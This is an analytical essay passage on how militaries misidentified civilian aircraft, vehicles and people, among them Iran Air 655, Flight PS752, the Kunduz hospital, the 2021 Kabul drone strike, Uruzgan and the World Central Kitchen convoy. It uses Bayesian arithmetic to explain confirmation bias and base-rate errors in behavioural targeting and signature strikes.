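With invented values of 0.99 for *p* and 0.05 for *b*, the aircraft is 99% likely to be a fighter if the code certainly came from it (*a* = 1). If there is only an even chance that it did (*a* = 0.5), the probability drops to 52%, but an operator who never asks where the code came from is still treating *a* as 1.

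### Iran Air Flight 655

On July 3, 1988, the US cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iran Air Airbus over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The fullest account is the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), which Rear Admiral William Fogarty led. His team had the tapes from Aegis, the ship's combat system, so they could compare the aircraft's recorded track with what the crew remembered.

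The Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off, 27 minutes late, from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that served both civil and military aircraft. US forces in the Gulf had orders to label every track originating in Iran "unknown assumed enemy", so the crew suspected the airliner from the start. They had about seven minutes to determine what it was.

As the airliner took off, the ship's identification supervisor selected its track and sent an IFF query, which placed the range gate over Bandar Abbas. The gate did not follow the track automatically, and the supervisor left it there for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew towards the ship. The supervisor's panel then registered a Mode II reply with code 1100, which US intelligence associated with Iranian F-14 fighters.

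The investigators thought the reply had probably come from a military aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas. The weather that morning was trapping radio waves near the sea surface, an effect called ducting that let signals travel unusually far. The investigators could not identify the aircraft, and it need not have been an F-14. The airliner sent only a Mode III code, 6760, from take-off until the missiles hit. Aegis, which matched IFF replies to tracks, recorded only that code.

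The supervisor announced a possible F-14 over the internal voice network, and another operator added the mistaken label "F-14" to the aircraft's track on the large screens that the captain and senior officers were watching. Those screens could not show altitude in real time, so the officers had to look at a separate console to see that the aircraft was climbing.

The track number created a second opportunity for confusion. The Vincennes had first called the airliner 4474. The frigate USS Sides reported the same aircraft as 4131, and the Vincennes's system correctly merged the two tracks and kept 4131. About three minutes later, the British destroyer HMS Manchester used 4474 for a friendly strike aircraft more than 100 miles away. An operator on the Vincennes then selected 4474 for five seconds, while the strike aircraft was flying at 448 knots.

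Some later analysts have suspected that crew members looked up the old number and mistook the distant aircraft's data for the airliner's. Fogarty's team concluded that no tracks were mixed up over the data link because 4131 had never referred to two aircraft at once, but that does not rule out someone looking up 4474. At least two crew members later remembered the airliner flying at 445 or 450 knots, when Aegis had it at about 380. That fits the theory, but memories recorded after the event are weak evidence, and the tapes did not capture what the captain and the officers beside him selected on their consoles, so the question remains open.

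The sharpest conflict between the tapes and the crew concerns altitude. US Department of Defense investigators set the recorded values beside what individual operators remembered:

| Distance from the ship (nautical miles) | Recorded altitude (feet) | Altitude one operator recalled (feet) |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 8,400 | 12,000 |
| 22 | 9,200 | 10,300 |
| 15 | 11,000 | 7,700 |
| 10 | 12,950 | 7,800 |

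The right-hand column combines the memories of several people, though other people remembered some of the altitudes correctly. The airliner never descended before the missiles hit it. But in the half-minute before Captain Will Rogers decided to fire, the tactical information coordinator, a petty officer who passed air data to the command team, was reporting that it was descending.

Fogarty suggested two simple explanations. The coordinator may have called out only the falling distance, which listeners took for altitude, or may have confused the two numbers on the console. The airliner's wreck was falling through 7,800 feet 33 seconds after the first missile struck, which is probably where that figure came from. Some of the crew may have remembered a real reading but attached it to the wrong moment.

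Fogarty also consulted a Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist. They proposed "scenario fulfilment", now the best-known phrase in the report, in which a person under stress unconsciously distorts incoming data to fit a story they already believe. The coordinator was convinced that an F-14 was attacking, and an attacking aircraft would be expected to dive. Scenario fulfilment is an extreme form of confirmation bias because the person misperceives the evidence as well as misinterpreting it. However, the experts arrived after the hearings had closed, and the coordinator may simply have read out the wrong number.

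The crew had the data to check both the aircraft's transponder code and its altitude. Moving the range gate onto the airliner and sending another query would have returned only the Mode III code. The coordinator remembered repeating the query and getting only that code, but kept the F-14 label. The consoles also showed the altitude, and General George Crist, then head of US Central Command, wrote that Rogers's air-warfare adviser could have seen the climb by glancing at the readout in front of him. On the Sides, some of the crew watched the aircraft climb and thought it was a scheduled airliner.

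Senior officers disagreed about whether the errors decided the outcome. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought they probably had not. He argued that an attacker could send a civilian code, and that even without the F-14 report the aircraft would have remained "assumed hostile" because it was ignoring warnings and approaching a ship in combat. Crist thought the final report of a descent might have been pivotal, and Fogarty's team wrote that Rogers might not have fired had he relied on Aegis data alone. Crowe's argument is persuasive about the code but less so about the altitude, because Rogers had already held fire when the aircraft came within 20 miles and later listed the descent among his reasons for shooting.

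The mistake persisted after the engagement. The crew of the Vincennes reported that they had shot down an F-14. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* reports that Crowe first told the public that the aircraft had been diving and was outside its normal air corridor. Fogarty found that it had been climbing inside the corridor.

### Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752

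On January 8, 2020, an air-defence unit of Iran's Revolutionary Guards shot down a Ukrainian airliner that had just left Tehran's main international airport, killing all 176 people on board. Iran had fired missiles at US forces in Iraq about four hours earlier and expected retaliation. The unit operated a Tor-M1, a vehicle that carries short-range missiles and its own radar.

The Civil Aviation Organization of Iran's *PS752 Accident Investigation* (2020) traced the error to the crew's failure to align the system with north after moving the vehicle, which made every direction on the operator's display 107 degrees too high. Iran's final report, published in March 2021, put the figure at 105 degrees.

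Bearings run clockwise from north, so 90 degrees is east and 180 is south. When the radar detected the airliner, its true bearing from the unit was 143 degrees, roughly southeast, and it was flying on a course of 309 degrees, roughly northwest. Adding the error gives

apparent bearing = 143 + 107 = 250 degrees, and

apparent course = 309 + 107 − 360 = 56 degrees.

An aircraft climbing out of the airport, which lay to the southeast, therefore seemed to be coming from the west-southwest, on the side facing Iraq, and flying northeast towards Tehran. The Iranian report's text gives the false course as 52 degrees, but Binnie (2020) noticed that its map gives 56, which is the correct result of the arithmetic. With the final report's figure of 105 degrees, the bearing would be 248 degrees and the course 54, which makes no practical difference.

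The tracker linked the readings to the correct aircraft here, but the whole picture was rotated relative to the map. A rotation leaves an aircraft's speed, altitude and distance from the unit unchanged. It also preserves the angle between the aircraft's course and a direct line to the unit, which was 14 degrees both in reality and on the display. The track therefore looked normal, although an aircraft 12 km away appeared about 19 km from its true position. Someone could find the error only by checking the display against an object whose position they already knew.

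According to the Iranian account, the operator tried to report the target 25 seconds after detecting it, but the message did not get through. Twenty seconds later, the operator fired the first missile without the required permission, and a second missile followed half a minute after that. A Guards commander said the operator had mistaken the airliner for a cruise missile, and that the air-defence network had warned its units several times that night of incoming cruise missiles.

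Canada, which lost 55 citizens and 30 permanent residents, had a team of officials examine this account using public and classified information. The government's *The Downing of Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752* (2021) accepts much of it. The team found that a misalignment was consistent with the vehicle's technical specifications and thought the operator had probably mistaken the airliner for a hostile target. It found no evidence that anyone had planned the attack or authorised the launch.

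The Canadian team disputed Iran's account of the hours beforehand. Iran's final report said the crew had moved the vehicle 100 metres at 4:54 a.m. and left it on standby until 6:07, five minutes before the airliner took off. The team doubted that a unit on the highest alert would stand idle for over an hour. It also noted that such a short move does not normally require the crew to realign the system.

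The dispute matters because four airliners had taken off from the same airport on similar paths between 5:00 and 5:39. If the radar was on, each would probably have appeared to come from the same wrong direction, and the crew and their commanders could have noticed that airliners seemed to be arriving from Iraq. The Canadian team thought the unit had very likely discussed earlier flights with its command, but it inferred this largely from Iran's stated procedures and published no record of such conversations.

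The team also could not confirm that the operator's failed call took place. It found no sign of jamming and thought that if communications did fail, an overloaded network was a more likely cause. Its broadest objection was to blaming the operator alone, because Iranian authorities had placed missile units near a working airport, kept the airspace open and rated the risk of misidentifying departing flights as low.

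Comparing one airliner's position on the unit's display with its position on civilian radar would have exposed the rotation. According to Iran, its military had the civilian data and had cleared this flight to start its engines at 5:55, less than 20 minutes before the launch. Nobody outside Iran has established whether the flight data reached the unit or its immediate commanders. If it did not, the people deciding whether to fire lacked information that their own armed forces had and that would have identified the airliner.

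The operator also had evidence that the misalignment did not affect, because it could not make a climbing aircraft appear to descend or change its apparent speed. It is less clear how much this should have helped, and the Government of Canada's review is not quite consistent about it. One passage says that a properly used Tor should let an operator tell a large airliner from a cruise missile, while another says that the system cannot easily do so on its own. An IFF query might not have identified the aircraft, because Russian equipment may use a different radio band from civilian transponders, and the review team did not know what equipment this vehicle carried. The vehicle type also has a camera, which might have shown the airliner's flashing lights in the dark if it was working.

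### The Kunduz hospital

On October 3, 2015, the crew of a US AC-130 gunship over Kunduz, in northern Afghanistan, had the right coordinates for its target but matched them to the wrong building. The crew fired on a trauma hospital run by the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF). MSF counted 42 dead, including patients, staff and relatives caring for patients.

According to the investigation US Central Command released in April 2016, Afghan forces working with US special forces had asked for a strike on an Afghan intelligence service building that they said the Taliban had seized. They supplied its coordinates, and the aircraft's crew entered them into the targeting system. But the crew had moved to a wider orbit because they believed someone had fired a missile at them earlier. The system was less accurate at that distance, so the sensors pointed at an open field about 300 metres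 from the intended building.

The empty field could not be the target, which was good evidence that something was wrong with the coordinates, the sensors or the way the two had been combined. The crew instead looked nearby for a building that fitted the verbal description from the ground. They settled on the hospital, a large compound about 400 metres from the real target. Troops on the ground could not see the building the crew had chosen, so the two sides could agree on a description over the radio while thinking of different places.

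A description such as "a large building inside a walled compound" can fit many sites in a city. It is useful for confirming a building already located by coordinates, because a wrong building is unlikely to be at that spot and also fit the description. Searching a neighbourhood for anything that fits is a much weaker test. If, for illustration, each of ten wrong compounds nearby independently has a 20% chance of fitting, the chance that at least one fits is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%.

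The crew could have corrected the mistake when the aircraft returned to a closer orbit and the targeting system pointed correctly to the intelligence building, but they stayed with the compound they had picked out by its description. They had both that compound's position and the coordinates from the ground, and comparing the two would have shown a gap of several hundred metres.

Comparing the compound with the no-strike list would have identified it as a hospital. MSF had sent the hospital's coordinates to US and Afghan authorities again on September 29, four days before the attack, and the site was on the list. The crew did not have the list. They had taken off early, without a full briefing, to help troops under fire, and a communications failure in flight kept them from receiving more information.

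MSF does not accept this series of errors as a sufficient explanation. Its own review, published in November 2015, found no armed fighters or fighting in the compound, and found that the gunship had repeatedly hit the main hospital building while leaving the surrounding ones comparatively undamaged. The charity asked for an independent international inquiry, which never took place. The pattern of damage shows that the crew aimed at the main building, but it doesn't show what they believed the building was. The pattern is consistent with the US military's finding of misidentification, though the military was investigating its own attack.

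MSF staff began calling military contacts about ten minutes after the firing started, but the attack continued. It lasted about half an hour according to the US investigation and around an hour according to MSF's review. Headquarters at Bagram airfield had the information it needed to stop the strike before it began. About a minute before opening fire, the crew radioed the coordinates of its target. They were the hospital's coordinates, and headquarters had access to the no-strike list, but nobody there checked them against it in time.

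## Confirmation bias: how a first guess survives contrary evidence

The gunship crew at Kunduz stayed with the building they had first picked out, even when their targeting system correctly pointed to a different one. Confirmation bias, the habit of reading new evidence as support for what one already believes, may explain this. The "scenario fulfilment" suspected on the Vincennes would be an extreme case, and language models can show the bias too. Confirmation bias can do great damage when people watch a suspect for hours, because they have more chances to misread what they see and tend to trust their conclusion more after watching for so long.

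### The arithmetic of a biased reading

Bayes' rule has a form that suits a long run of observations. It uses odds, so a 1% chance becomes 1 to 99. Each observation multiplies the odds by a number called its likelihood ratio:

posterior odds = prior odds × *LR*₁ × *LR*₂ × … × *LR*ₙ,

where, for a car that may be carrying a bomb,

*LR* = P(observation | bomb) / P(observation | no bomb).

Suppose analysts give a car a 1% chance of carrying a bomb, then see the driver lift a heavy container into the boot. If 60% of bombers and 60% of drivers who carry water home would do this on a given day, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds of a bomb stay at 1 to 99. They would still be 1 to 99 after ten such observations.

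A biased observer considers how well the container fits a bomber but not how well it fits anyone else. Suppose this observer makes the fairly small mistake of treating each neutral observation as twice as likely from a bomber as from anyone else. After ten such observations, the odds have grown by a factor of 2¹⁰, or 1,024, and the 1% suspicion has become 91%.

| Neutral observations | Fair observer | Observer who counts each as 2 |
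|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% |
| 3 | 1% | 7% |
| 5 | 1% | 24% |
| 7 | 1% | 56% |
| 10 | 1% | 91% |

Longer surveillance can therefore raise confidence without adding any knowledge. It also makes the belief harder to dislodge. Suppose an eleventh observation is strong evidence of innocence, with a likelihood ratio of 1/20. The fair observer's estimate of the chance of a bomb drops to 0.05%. The biased observer's estimate is still 34% if they weigh this observation correctly, and 84% if they discount it to 1/2.

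A simple test can expose this error. Before looking, an observer's present belief must equal the average of the beliefs that the possible results would produce, weighted by how likely each result is:

P(bomb) = P(seen) × P(bomb | seen) + P(not seen) × P(bomb | not seen).

If seeing a weapon in the video would strengthen someone's suspicion, then seeing none has to weaken it, at least slightly. If their suspicion grows either way, they are not learning from the video.

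Adding more analysts doesn't necessarily help. Suppose an analyst calls a car suspicious 80% of the time when it carries a bomb and 20% of the time when it doesn't. If three analysts make independent errors and all call the car suspicious, the probability of a bomb rises from an initial 1% to 39%. But if the second and third have heard the first opinion and always agree with it, their agreement adds no evidence, and the probability should rise to only about 4%. Analysts who share a briefing, a video feed and a hypothesis are usually somewhere between these extremes.

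### Kabul, August 29, 2021

On August 26, 2021, a suicide bomber killed 13 US service members and at least 170 Afghans at Kabul airport, where US forces were evacuating people. Three days later, the US military killed an aid worker and nine other civilians in a drone strike that it believed would stop another attack.

General Kenneth McKenzie said at a briefing for U.S. Central Command (2021) that the strike team had received more than 60 reports of imminent threats in the 36 hours before the strike, including rockets, suicide vests and car bombs. The reports repeatedly mentioned that ISIS-K, the Afghan branch of the Islamic State, would use a white Toyota Corolla. The team also had intelligence on a compound where the group's planners were thought to be working, and up to six Reaper drones watched it that morning.

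Zemari Ahmadi, an engineer for a California-based aid group, was running the day's errands in the white Corolla that stopped there at 8:52. The drones followed the car for eight hours. The table compares McKenzie's timeline with what Khan (2023), in *Military Investigation Reveals How the U.S. Botched a Drone Strike in Kabul*, and other reporters established about the same events.

| Time | What the drones showed | How analysts read it | What was happening |
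|---|---|---|---|
| 8:52 a.m. | The car stops and the men in it receive a bag | Contact with ISIS-K planners | Ahmadi collects a laptop from his employer's home |
| 11:19 a.m. | Men unload bags and jugs at another compound | A possible match for a cell leader dropping off supplies | The men are at the aid group's office |
| 2:00–3:47 p.m. | Men load the boot with care | Explosives | Ahmadi is taking water home |
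| 4:11–4:39 p.m. | Passengers get out at several places | Part of an erratic route meant to avoid cameras | Ahmadi is driving colleagues home |
| 4:51 p.m. | The car backs into a walled courtyard and a man approaches | A staging point and an accomplice | Ahmadi is home, and the man is a cousin |

Several of these observations had likelihood ratios close to 1. Corollas are the most common vehicles in Afghanistan, as Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike* points out, and people in a city with unreliable water carry containers. The supply report may have deserved some weight because it arrived at about the time the men were unloading. But with 60 reports, at least one was likely to match something the driver did. If each had a 5% chance of fitting something an ordinary driver did that day, the chance of at least one match would be about 95%.

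The team had watched the car spend much of the day at an aid organisation, which should have counted heavily against the first guess. But according to the NZ Herald, commanders did not know what the compound was, so a trip between colleagues' homes and an office looked like a series of stops at suspicious addresses.

More contrary evidence came near the end. New intelligence indicated that the airport attack had been delayed to the next day, which weakened the case for firing at once, but the team worried about losing the car and went ahead. A child was visible on the video two minutes before the launch, and Just Security reports that the inspector general later said four adults and two children were in view nine seconds before it. Nobody in the strike cell noticed them. CIA analysts watching through the agency's own drone saw children moments before impact, but their warning did not reach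 the strike cell in time.

The missile hit at 4:53. It killed three men and seven children, the youngest aged two, according to the list of victims published by CIVIC, a group that works to protect civilians in war. The team saw a large fireball and took it as proof that the car had held explosives. A later analysis found that the most likely cause of the fireball was a propane tank behind the car, though it could not exclude a small amount of explosive.

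The original intelligence was roughly correct. Rockets hit the airport the next day, fired from about 200 metres from the building where Ahmadi had first stopped, and reporters identified the launch vehicle as a white Toyota. The first error was therefore one of data association, attaching the report to the wrong car. This error also used up surveillance capacity. McKenzie said his forces had tracked nobody else as closely, and they never found the Corolla linked to the attackers.

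### What the Kabul investigations found

Lieutenant General Sami Said, the inspector general of the US Air Force, reviewed the strike that autumn. His team interviewed 29 people under oath, 22 of them directly involved. The published summary, the U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into 29 Aug CIVCAS in Afghanistan* (2021), attributes the civilian casualties to "execution errors combined with confirmation bias and communication breakdowns" and finds no violation of law. It recommends procedures to reduce confirmation bias, wider sharing of information during an operation, and a review of how strike teams check for civilians.

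The inspector general told reporters that the team's conclusions were wrong but "not unreasonable" given the information it had. He also said the same intelligence could be read as benign (Stars and Stripes, 2021). If both readings were about equally natural, the observations did little to distinguish a bomber from an aid worker, and eight hours of them should have left the team about as unsure as it was at the start. The classified report describes further links between Ahmadi's car and the one in the intelligence, which may have been real evidence, but outsiders cannot weigh them.

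McKenzie cited the eight hours of surveillance to show that the strike was not rushed, then told the same briefing that there had been no time to learn the normal pattern of life. The inspector general also stressed the lack of time. Both points can be true, because eight hours of surveillance can produce many ambiguous observations without showing how people in a neighbourhood usually behave. Just Security argued that a method refined over two decades should already have included a check on something as familiar as confirmation bias.

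In January 2023, Khan published findings from 66 partly redacted pages of Central Command's own investigation, which she had obtained through a lawsuit. The pages show that analysts judged a package to be explosives from its size and its "careful handling". One official took the man at the gate for part of the plot, largely because someone shut the gate behind the car and someone ran in the courtyard. These inferences depended on already believing that the car was a threat. Analysts identified the package as a bomb because they suspected the car, then counted the supposed bomb as further evidence for that suspicion.

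The files also show that the military stood by its first guess despite early contrary evidence. Within 20 minutes, officials learned that analysts had seen possible civilian casualties on the video. Within three hours, analysts going through it frame by frame had concluded that three children were dead, and an officer told two senior commanders. Central Command still announced that day that it had "no indications" of civilian casualties, and the military kept saying for more than two weeks that it had hit an Islamic State target. The released pages don't establish whether this was due to bias, poor communication or reluctance to admit a mistake.

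### Uruzgan, 2010: a disagreement on the record

The evidence of what people were thinking during the Kabul strike comes from interviews held afterward. For an earlier strike, in the Afghan province of Uruzgan, a transcript records what a drone crew said as they watched.

Before dawn on February 21, 2010, US special forces landed near the village of Khod to look for a Taliban explosives factory. They intercepted radio calls for fighters to gather, and an aircraft spotted vehicles on a nearby road. A Predator crew in Nevada followed the vehicles for about four hours, while image analysts in Florida, known as screeners, watched the same video and sent typed messages. The passengers were civilians from the Hazara minority, travelling together in the dark because they feared the Taliban.

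Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (3)*, a reconstruction by the geographer Derek Gregory, follows the exchanges minute by minute. The camera operator noticed cold spots on the passengers' chests, and the pilot answered that men wrapped things in their clothes so that nobody could identify them. The crew would have treated a visible rifle as evidence that the passengers were fighters, but they treated the absence of one as evidence too, which breaks the rule about averages given above. When the passengers stopped for the dawn prayer, the camera operator remarked that this was what the Taliban do, although millions of other Afghans do the same.

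At 5:36 the screeners reported at least one child, and two minutes later they reported two. The crew's camera operator doubted that children would be out at that hour, and the pilot complained that the screeners were quicker to see children than rifles. The pilot then told the air controller on the ground about two "possible children". Holder's *The centrality of militarised drone operators in militarised drone operations* describes how further negotiation changed the label to "adolescents", a category that restricted the use of force much less.

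The screeners were looking at the same pictures as the crew but were less committed to the crew's story, and they were right about the children. They were not fully independent, though, and had agreed with the crew about rifles that the passengers turned out not to have. When the screeners reported another weapon, the pilot described making a radio call and then finding that they had written the same thing. The crew was now using the screeners' reports to confirm its own view, although the screeners' job was to provide the expert reading in the first place.

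The military also came to treat its own guess as new information. The ground commander, relying partly on the crew's reports, asked for air cover as a precaution. By the time the request reached the helicopter crews, it described troops already in contact with the enemy. The helicopter crews had no reason to know that the reported emergency was based largely on a single interpretation of one video.

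The helicopters destroyed the vehicles at 8:46. By then the convoy was 21 km from Khod and had been driving west, away from the village, for almost three hours. The crew had explained this too, calling it "flanking". Women were visible near the wreckage within six minutes. U.S. Forces-Afghanistan's *U.S. releases Uruzgan investigation findings* (2010) reports up to 23 dead and 12 injured, while Holder reports that the military's investigations found at most 16 deaths and that most press accounts said 27.

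Major General Timothy McHale, who led the main inquiry, found that the drone crew had ignored or downplayed signs that the convoy was not an attacking force. He also blamed the ground commander's decision to fire, loosely defined terms, and command posts that failed to analyse the situation. He cleared the screeners of harming the decision, according to the Los Angeles Times (2011). In a second inquiry, Brigadier General Robert Otto of the Air Force agreed with McHale about the events but concluded that he had overstated the crew's importance.

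Holder rightly warns against using the transcript to explain the whole incident. It is so vivid that readers blame the people whose words they can read, and the crew seem to have been surprised when the order to attack finally came. The transcript is strong evidence of how the crew interpreted the video, but weak evidence of how much their interpretation decided the outcome. Gregory found that the night officer at a headquarters in Kandahar passively watched the same video on a giant screen and woke none of the more senior officers.

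### The World Central Kitchen convoy, 2024

On the night of April 1, 2024, Israeli drones fired on three cars belonging to World Central Kitchen, a charity that was delivering food in Gaza, and killed seven of its team. The Israeli military's internal inquiry, completed in less than 72 hours, found that the attackers had believed they were targeting Hamas, that the identification had been unprofessional, and that the mindset behind the decisions was wrong.

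Mark Binskin, a former head of Australia's armed forces, reviewed that inquiry for the Australian government. His report, DFAT's *Special Adviser Public Report on the Government of Israel's Response* (2024), agrees that the attack was not knowingly directed at the charity and finds that "a level of confirmation bias" probably made the misidentification worse. Binskin could not compel evidence, and the 90 minutes of unedited drone video he watched had no sound, so his finding on bias rests on less evidence than the Uruzgan transcript provides.

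The first guess had some support. As the aid trucks set off for a warehouse, a locally hired guard on top of one of them fired into the air. The brigade's fire support commander took this for a Hamas hijacking, a tactic the group had used before. The charity had cleared its vehicles, staff and route with the Israeli authorities in advance, but the details had not reached the brigade, and the drone operators could not see the logos on the car roofs at night. Binskin writes that officers who knew the plan saw the same events "through a different lens".

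At the warehouse, operators counted two to four gunmen among 15 to 20 people near the escort cars. Higher command refused permission to strike because the aid convoy was too close. The group then split up. The guards drove north to another warehouse, where drone video showed up to four gunmen getting out, while the charity's cars drove west. All the known gunmen had probably gone north, which was good evidence that the charity's cars were harmless. But an operator had reported seeing one of the charity's drivers put a gun into a car. Investigators who studied the video the next morning acknowledged that the report was mistaken.

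Brigade staff decided that the cars had become legitimate targets once they left the warehouse, although the division commander had ruled out further strikes around aid convoys that night. Between 11:09 and 11:13 the drones hit the three cars in turn, as survivors moved from each wreck to the next car. Nobody identified the target again before the second or third strike. The inquiry treated this omission as a breach of procedure, and it probably accounts for six of the seven deaths.

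Meanwhile, a liaison office had contacted the charity about the guns. The charity's US headquarters texted a worker in Gaza, who replied that the guards had fake guns. These exchanges seem to have continued after the cars had been hit. Ynetnews' *IDF admits to fatal missteps in misidentification of aid workers in Gaza* reports that the cars posed no immediate risk to troops, so there was apparently no urgent need to fire before the exchanges finished.

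Binskin also could not rule out that the charity had unknowingly hired guards with links to Hamas. If it had, the brigade was right to link the gunmen to Hamas but still wrong about the people it killed. Confirmation bias explains only part of that error, because the brigade also lacked the plan and disregarded an order.

### Do the proposed remedies work?

After the Kabul airstrike, the inspector general recommended a red team, a person or group whose job is to argue against the favoured interpretation (CBS News, *Pentagon probe found no negligence in botched Kabul airstrike*). The Pentagon's 2022 plan for protecting civilians added training on cognitive bias. Intelligence agencies already had a more elaborate tool, the analysis of competing hypotheses, which the CIA veteran Richards Heuer described in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999).

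In Heuer's method, an analyst lists every plausible explanation across the top of a table and every piece of evidence down the side, then marks whether each item is consistent with each explanation. Items that fit all the explanations equally well have a likelihood ratio of 1 and get no weight, which in principle corrects the error in the arithmetic above. The analyst then prefers the explanation with the least evidence against it, instead of the one with the most in its favour. A Kabul analyst who had listed "aid worker" beside "bomber" would have had to give the careful loading no weight, but the method can't help if nobody thinks of the aid worker explanation.

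The experiments are less encouraging. In *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses*, Lehner, Adelman and colleagues (2008) tested the method on 24 people and found that it reduced the bias only among participants without professional experience in analysis. In *The "Analysis of Competing Hypotheses" in Intelligence Analysis*, Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) randomly assigned 50 intelligence analysts to use the method or not. The trained analysts skipped some of its steps, the evidence that it reduced confirmation bias was mixed, and it may have made their judgements less consistent. Whitesmith (2019) found that the version taught by the British government had no effect on the share of participants who showed the bias.

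Analysts who used the method were also slightly less accurate than those who didn't, according to *Boosting Intelligence Analysts' Judgment Accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018). But the researchers reduced the typical error by 61% when they adjusted each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100% and then averaged them across analysts. Averaging works best when people make different mistakes, so it would help less in a strike cell where everyone has heard the same theory.

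*Productive Conflict in Group Decision Making* (Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey, 2002) reports the experiment most relevant to red teams, in which 201 employees and managers worked in groups of three. Groups whose members disagreed from the outset were less prone to a one-sided search for information than groups that used a devil's advocate. An officer told to play the sceptic may therefore achieve less than one who actually doubts the identification.

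Training has a more hopeful result. Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019) gave 290 graduate students a single session of debiasing training, some before and some after an unannounced written business case. Those trained beforehand were less likely to choose the inferior solution that fitted their first hypothesis. But none of these experiments had people watch live video with a suspected bomb three kilometres from their colleagues, so the results, whether good or null, do not transfer directly to a strike cell.

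The arithmetic also suggests asking somebody who hasn't heard the theory to describe the video. Context can change even what experts perceive. Dror, Charlton and Péron (2006) showed each of five fingerprint examiners a pair of prints that the examiner had declared a match years before, and said that the prints came from a notorious false match. Three now said that the prints did not match, one could not decide, and one still called them a match. The sample was tiny, and the study did not test whether withholding context prevents the bias. Still, a screener in Kabul asked only what the men were loading might have answered "containers". No screener could have learned from the video that the men worked for an aid group, so the team also needed someone to look up the address.

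## Inferring who is a combatant from patterns of behaviour

The strike teams in Kabul and Uruzgan started with one suspicious vehicle or convoy and misread what the people in it were doing. Some armies and intelligence agencies instead collect phone and location records for a whole population and search them for people who behave like known fighters. Fighters are a small minority almost everywhere, so even a low error rate among everyone else can produce more false suspects than real ones.

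### How a behavioural score works

Analysts begin with people they believe belong to the armed group. For each one they compute features, which are numbers describing behaviour, such as how many calls a phone receives in a day, how often it is in another town overnight, and how many of its contacts are already suspects. A learning algorithm finds combinations of features that are common among these people and rare in the population, and builds a formula that can score anyone. Somebody then sets a threshold, and the software flags everyone who scores above it.

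A classifier normally learns from confirmed examples of both classes. But no army has a list of confirmed civilians, so the algorithm compares the known members with many people whose status nobody has established. Human Rights Watch (2024), which examined the Israeli military's tools in Gaza, identifies this technique as positive-unlabelled learning.

The score measures how closely a person resembles a fighter, and some civilians score high for innocent reasons. A pharmacist in a town where fighters live, for example, will get calls from them. Human Rights Watch also objects that the algorithm's criteria have no basis in the laws of war, which presume that a person is a civilian.

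### The base-rate problem

Suppose a population of one million includes 10,000 members of an armed group, a base rate of 1%. A classifier correctly flags 90% of the members and wrongly flags 1% of non-members (its false positive rate). It therefore flags 9,000 members and 9,900 other people. Its precision, the share of flagged people who are members, is 9,000 out of 18,900, or 48%.

With *b* for the base rate, *d* for the share of members found and *f* for the false positive rate, the general formula is

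precision = *b* × *d* / (*b* × *d* + (1 − *b*) × *f*).

The classifier wrongly flags 9,900 people, who are 1% of the 990,000 non-members but most of the people on its list. A "1% error rate" can therefore describe a list that is mostly wrong, because the rate is a share of all non-members, not of everyone flagged.

Lowering the threshold identifies more members but also flags more non-members. The middle row below repeats the example above, and the other two rows use invented but plausible rates for the same classifier.

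| Threshold | Members found | Non-members flagged | True flags | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 50% | 0.1% | 5,000 | 990 | 83% |
| Middle | 90% | 1% | 9,000 | 9,900 | 48% |
| Loose | 97% | 5% | 9,700 | 49,500 | 16% |

The names added by loosening the threshold are correct less often than the average precision suggests. Moving from the strict threshold to the middle one adds 4,000 members and 8,910 others, so 31% of the new names are correct. Moving from the middle threshold to the loose one adds 700 members and 39,600 others, so fewer than one new name in 50 is correct. Which threshold to use depends on how much harm each kind of error does.

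Precision also changes when the same classifier is used on a different population. With the middle threshold, it would be 91% where one person in ten is a member and 8% where one in a thousand is. A tool that worked well on men detained after a battle could therefore fail badly when used on the population of a city.

Such a score can still be useful when combined with independent evidence. Suppose a second source has the same error rates and makes its mistakes independently. If analysts keep only the people whom both sources flag, 8,100 members and 99 others remain, a precision of almost 99%. A source that draws on the same phone records would help much less, because it would probably flag the same pharmacist.

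### US signature strikes

A signature strike is an attack on people whose names the attacker doesn't know but whose behaviour matches a "signature", a pattern associated with fighters. The CIA began using such strikes widely in Pakistan's tribal areas in 2008, and the US later extended them to Yemen. Officers judged the patterns, mostly from drone video and intercepted signals, but they inferred who was a fighter from observed behaviour, as a classifier would.

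The US government never published its criteria. In *One Hell of a Killing Machine* (2013), the legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller compiled 14 signatures from press reports. He judged some legally sufficient, such as planning attacks or handling explosives, and others insufficient, including consorting with known militants or being a man of military age in an area of known terrorist activity.

That last signature shows that some of these patterns are weak evidence that someone is a fighter. Suppose 1% of the people in a district are fighters, all of them men of military age, and a quarter of the other residents are also men of that age. Learning that someone is a man of military age raises the probability that he is a fighter from 1% to about 4%.

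One defence of the method is that soldiers in any war fire on enemies they can't name. Under the law, whether a person can be targeted depends on their status or conduct, and men firing mortars are lawful targets because of their conduct. This justifies strikes based on narrow signatures, but not those based on broad ones, which civilians in the same district also match.

Sceptics inside the government made the same complaint, the New York Times reported in 2012. They joked that the CIA would see three men doing jumping jacks and think it was a training camp, and said that men loading fertiliser onto a truck might be farmers. The newspaper also found that the US counted all military-age men killed in a strike zone as combatants unless intelligence later proved them innocent. Officials defended this as simple logic, arguing that people in an area of known terrorist activity, or with a senior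 al-Qaeda figure, were probably up to no good. In 2011 John Brennan, President Obama's counterterrorism adviser, had said that the strikes had not caused a single collateral death for nearly a year. This counting rule would have hidden most misidentifications of adult men.

Software's role in choosing the targets is less clear. The Jordan Times' *Killer algorithms*, an opinion piece by a critic, argues that the relatives of a Yemeni man named Faisal died because a semi-automated system had flagged them. The US had admitted attacking people it could not identify. But the piece infers the software's role from the shortage of human informants in Yemen and the heavy use of signals data there. This evidence makes the claim plausible but does not establish it.

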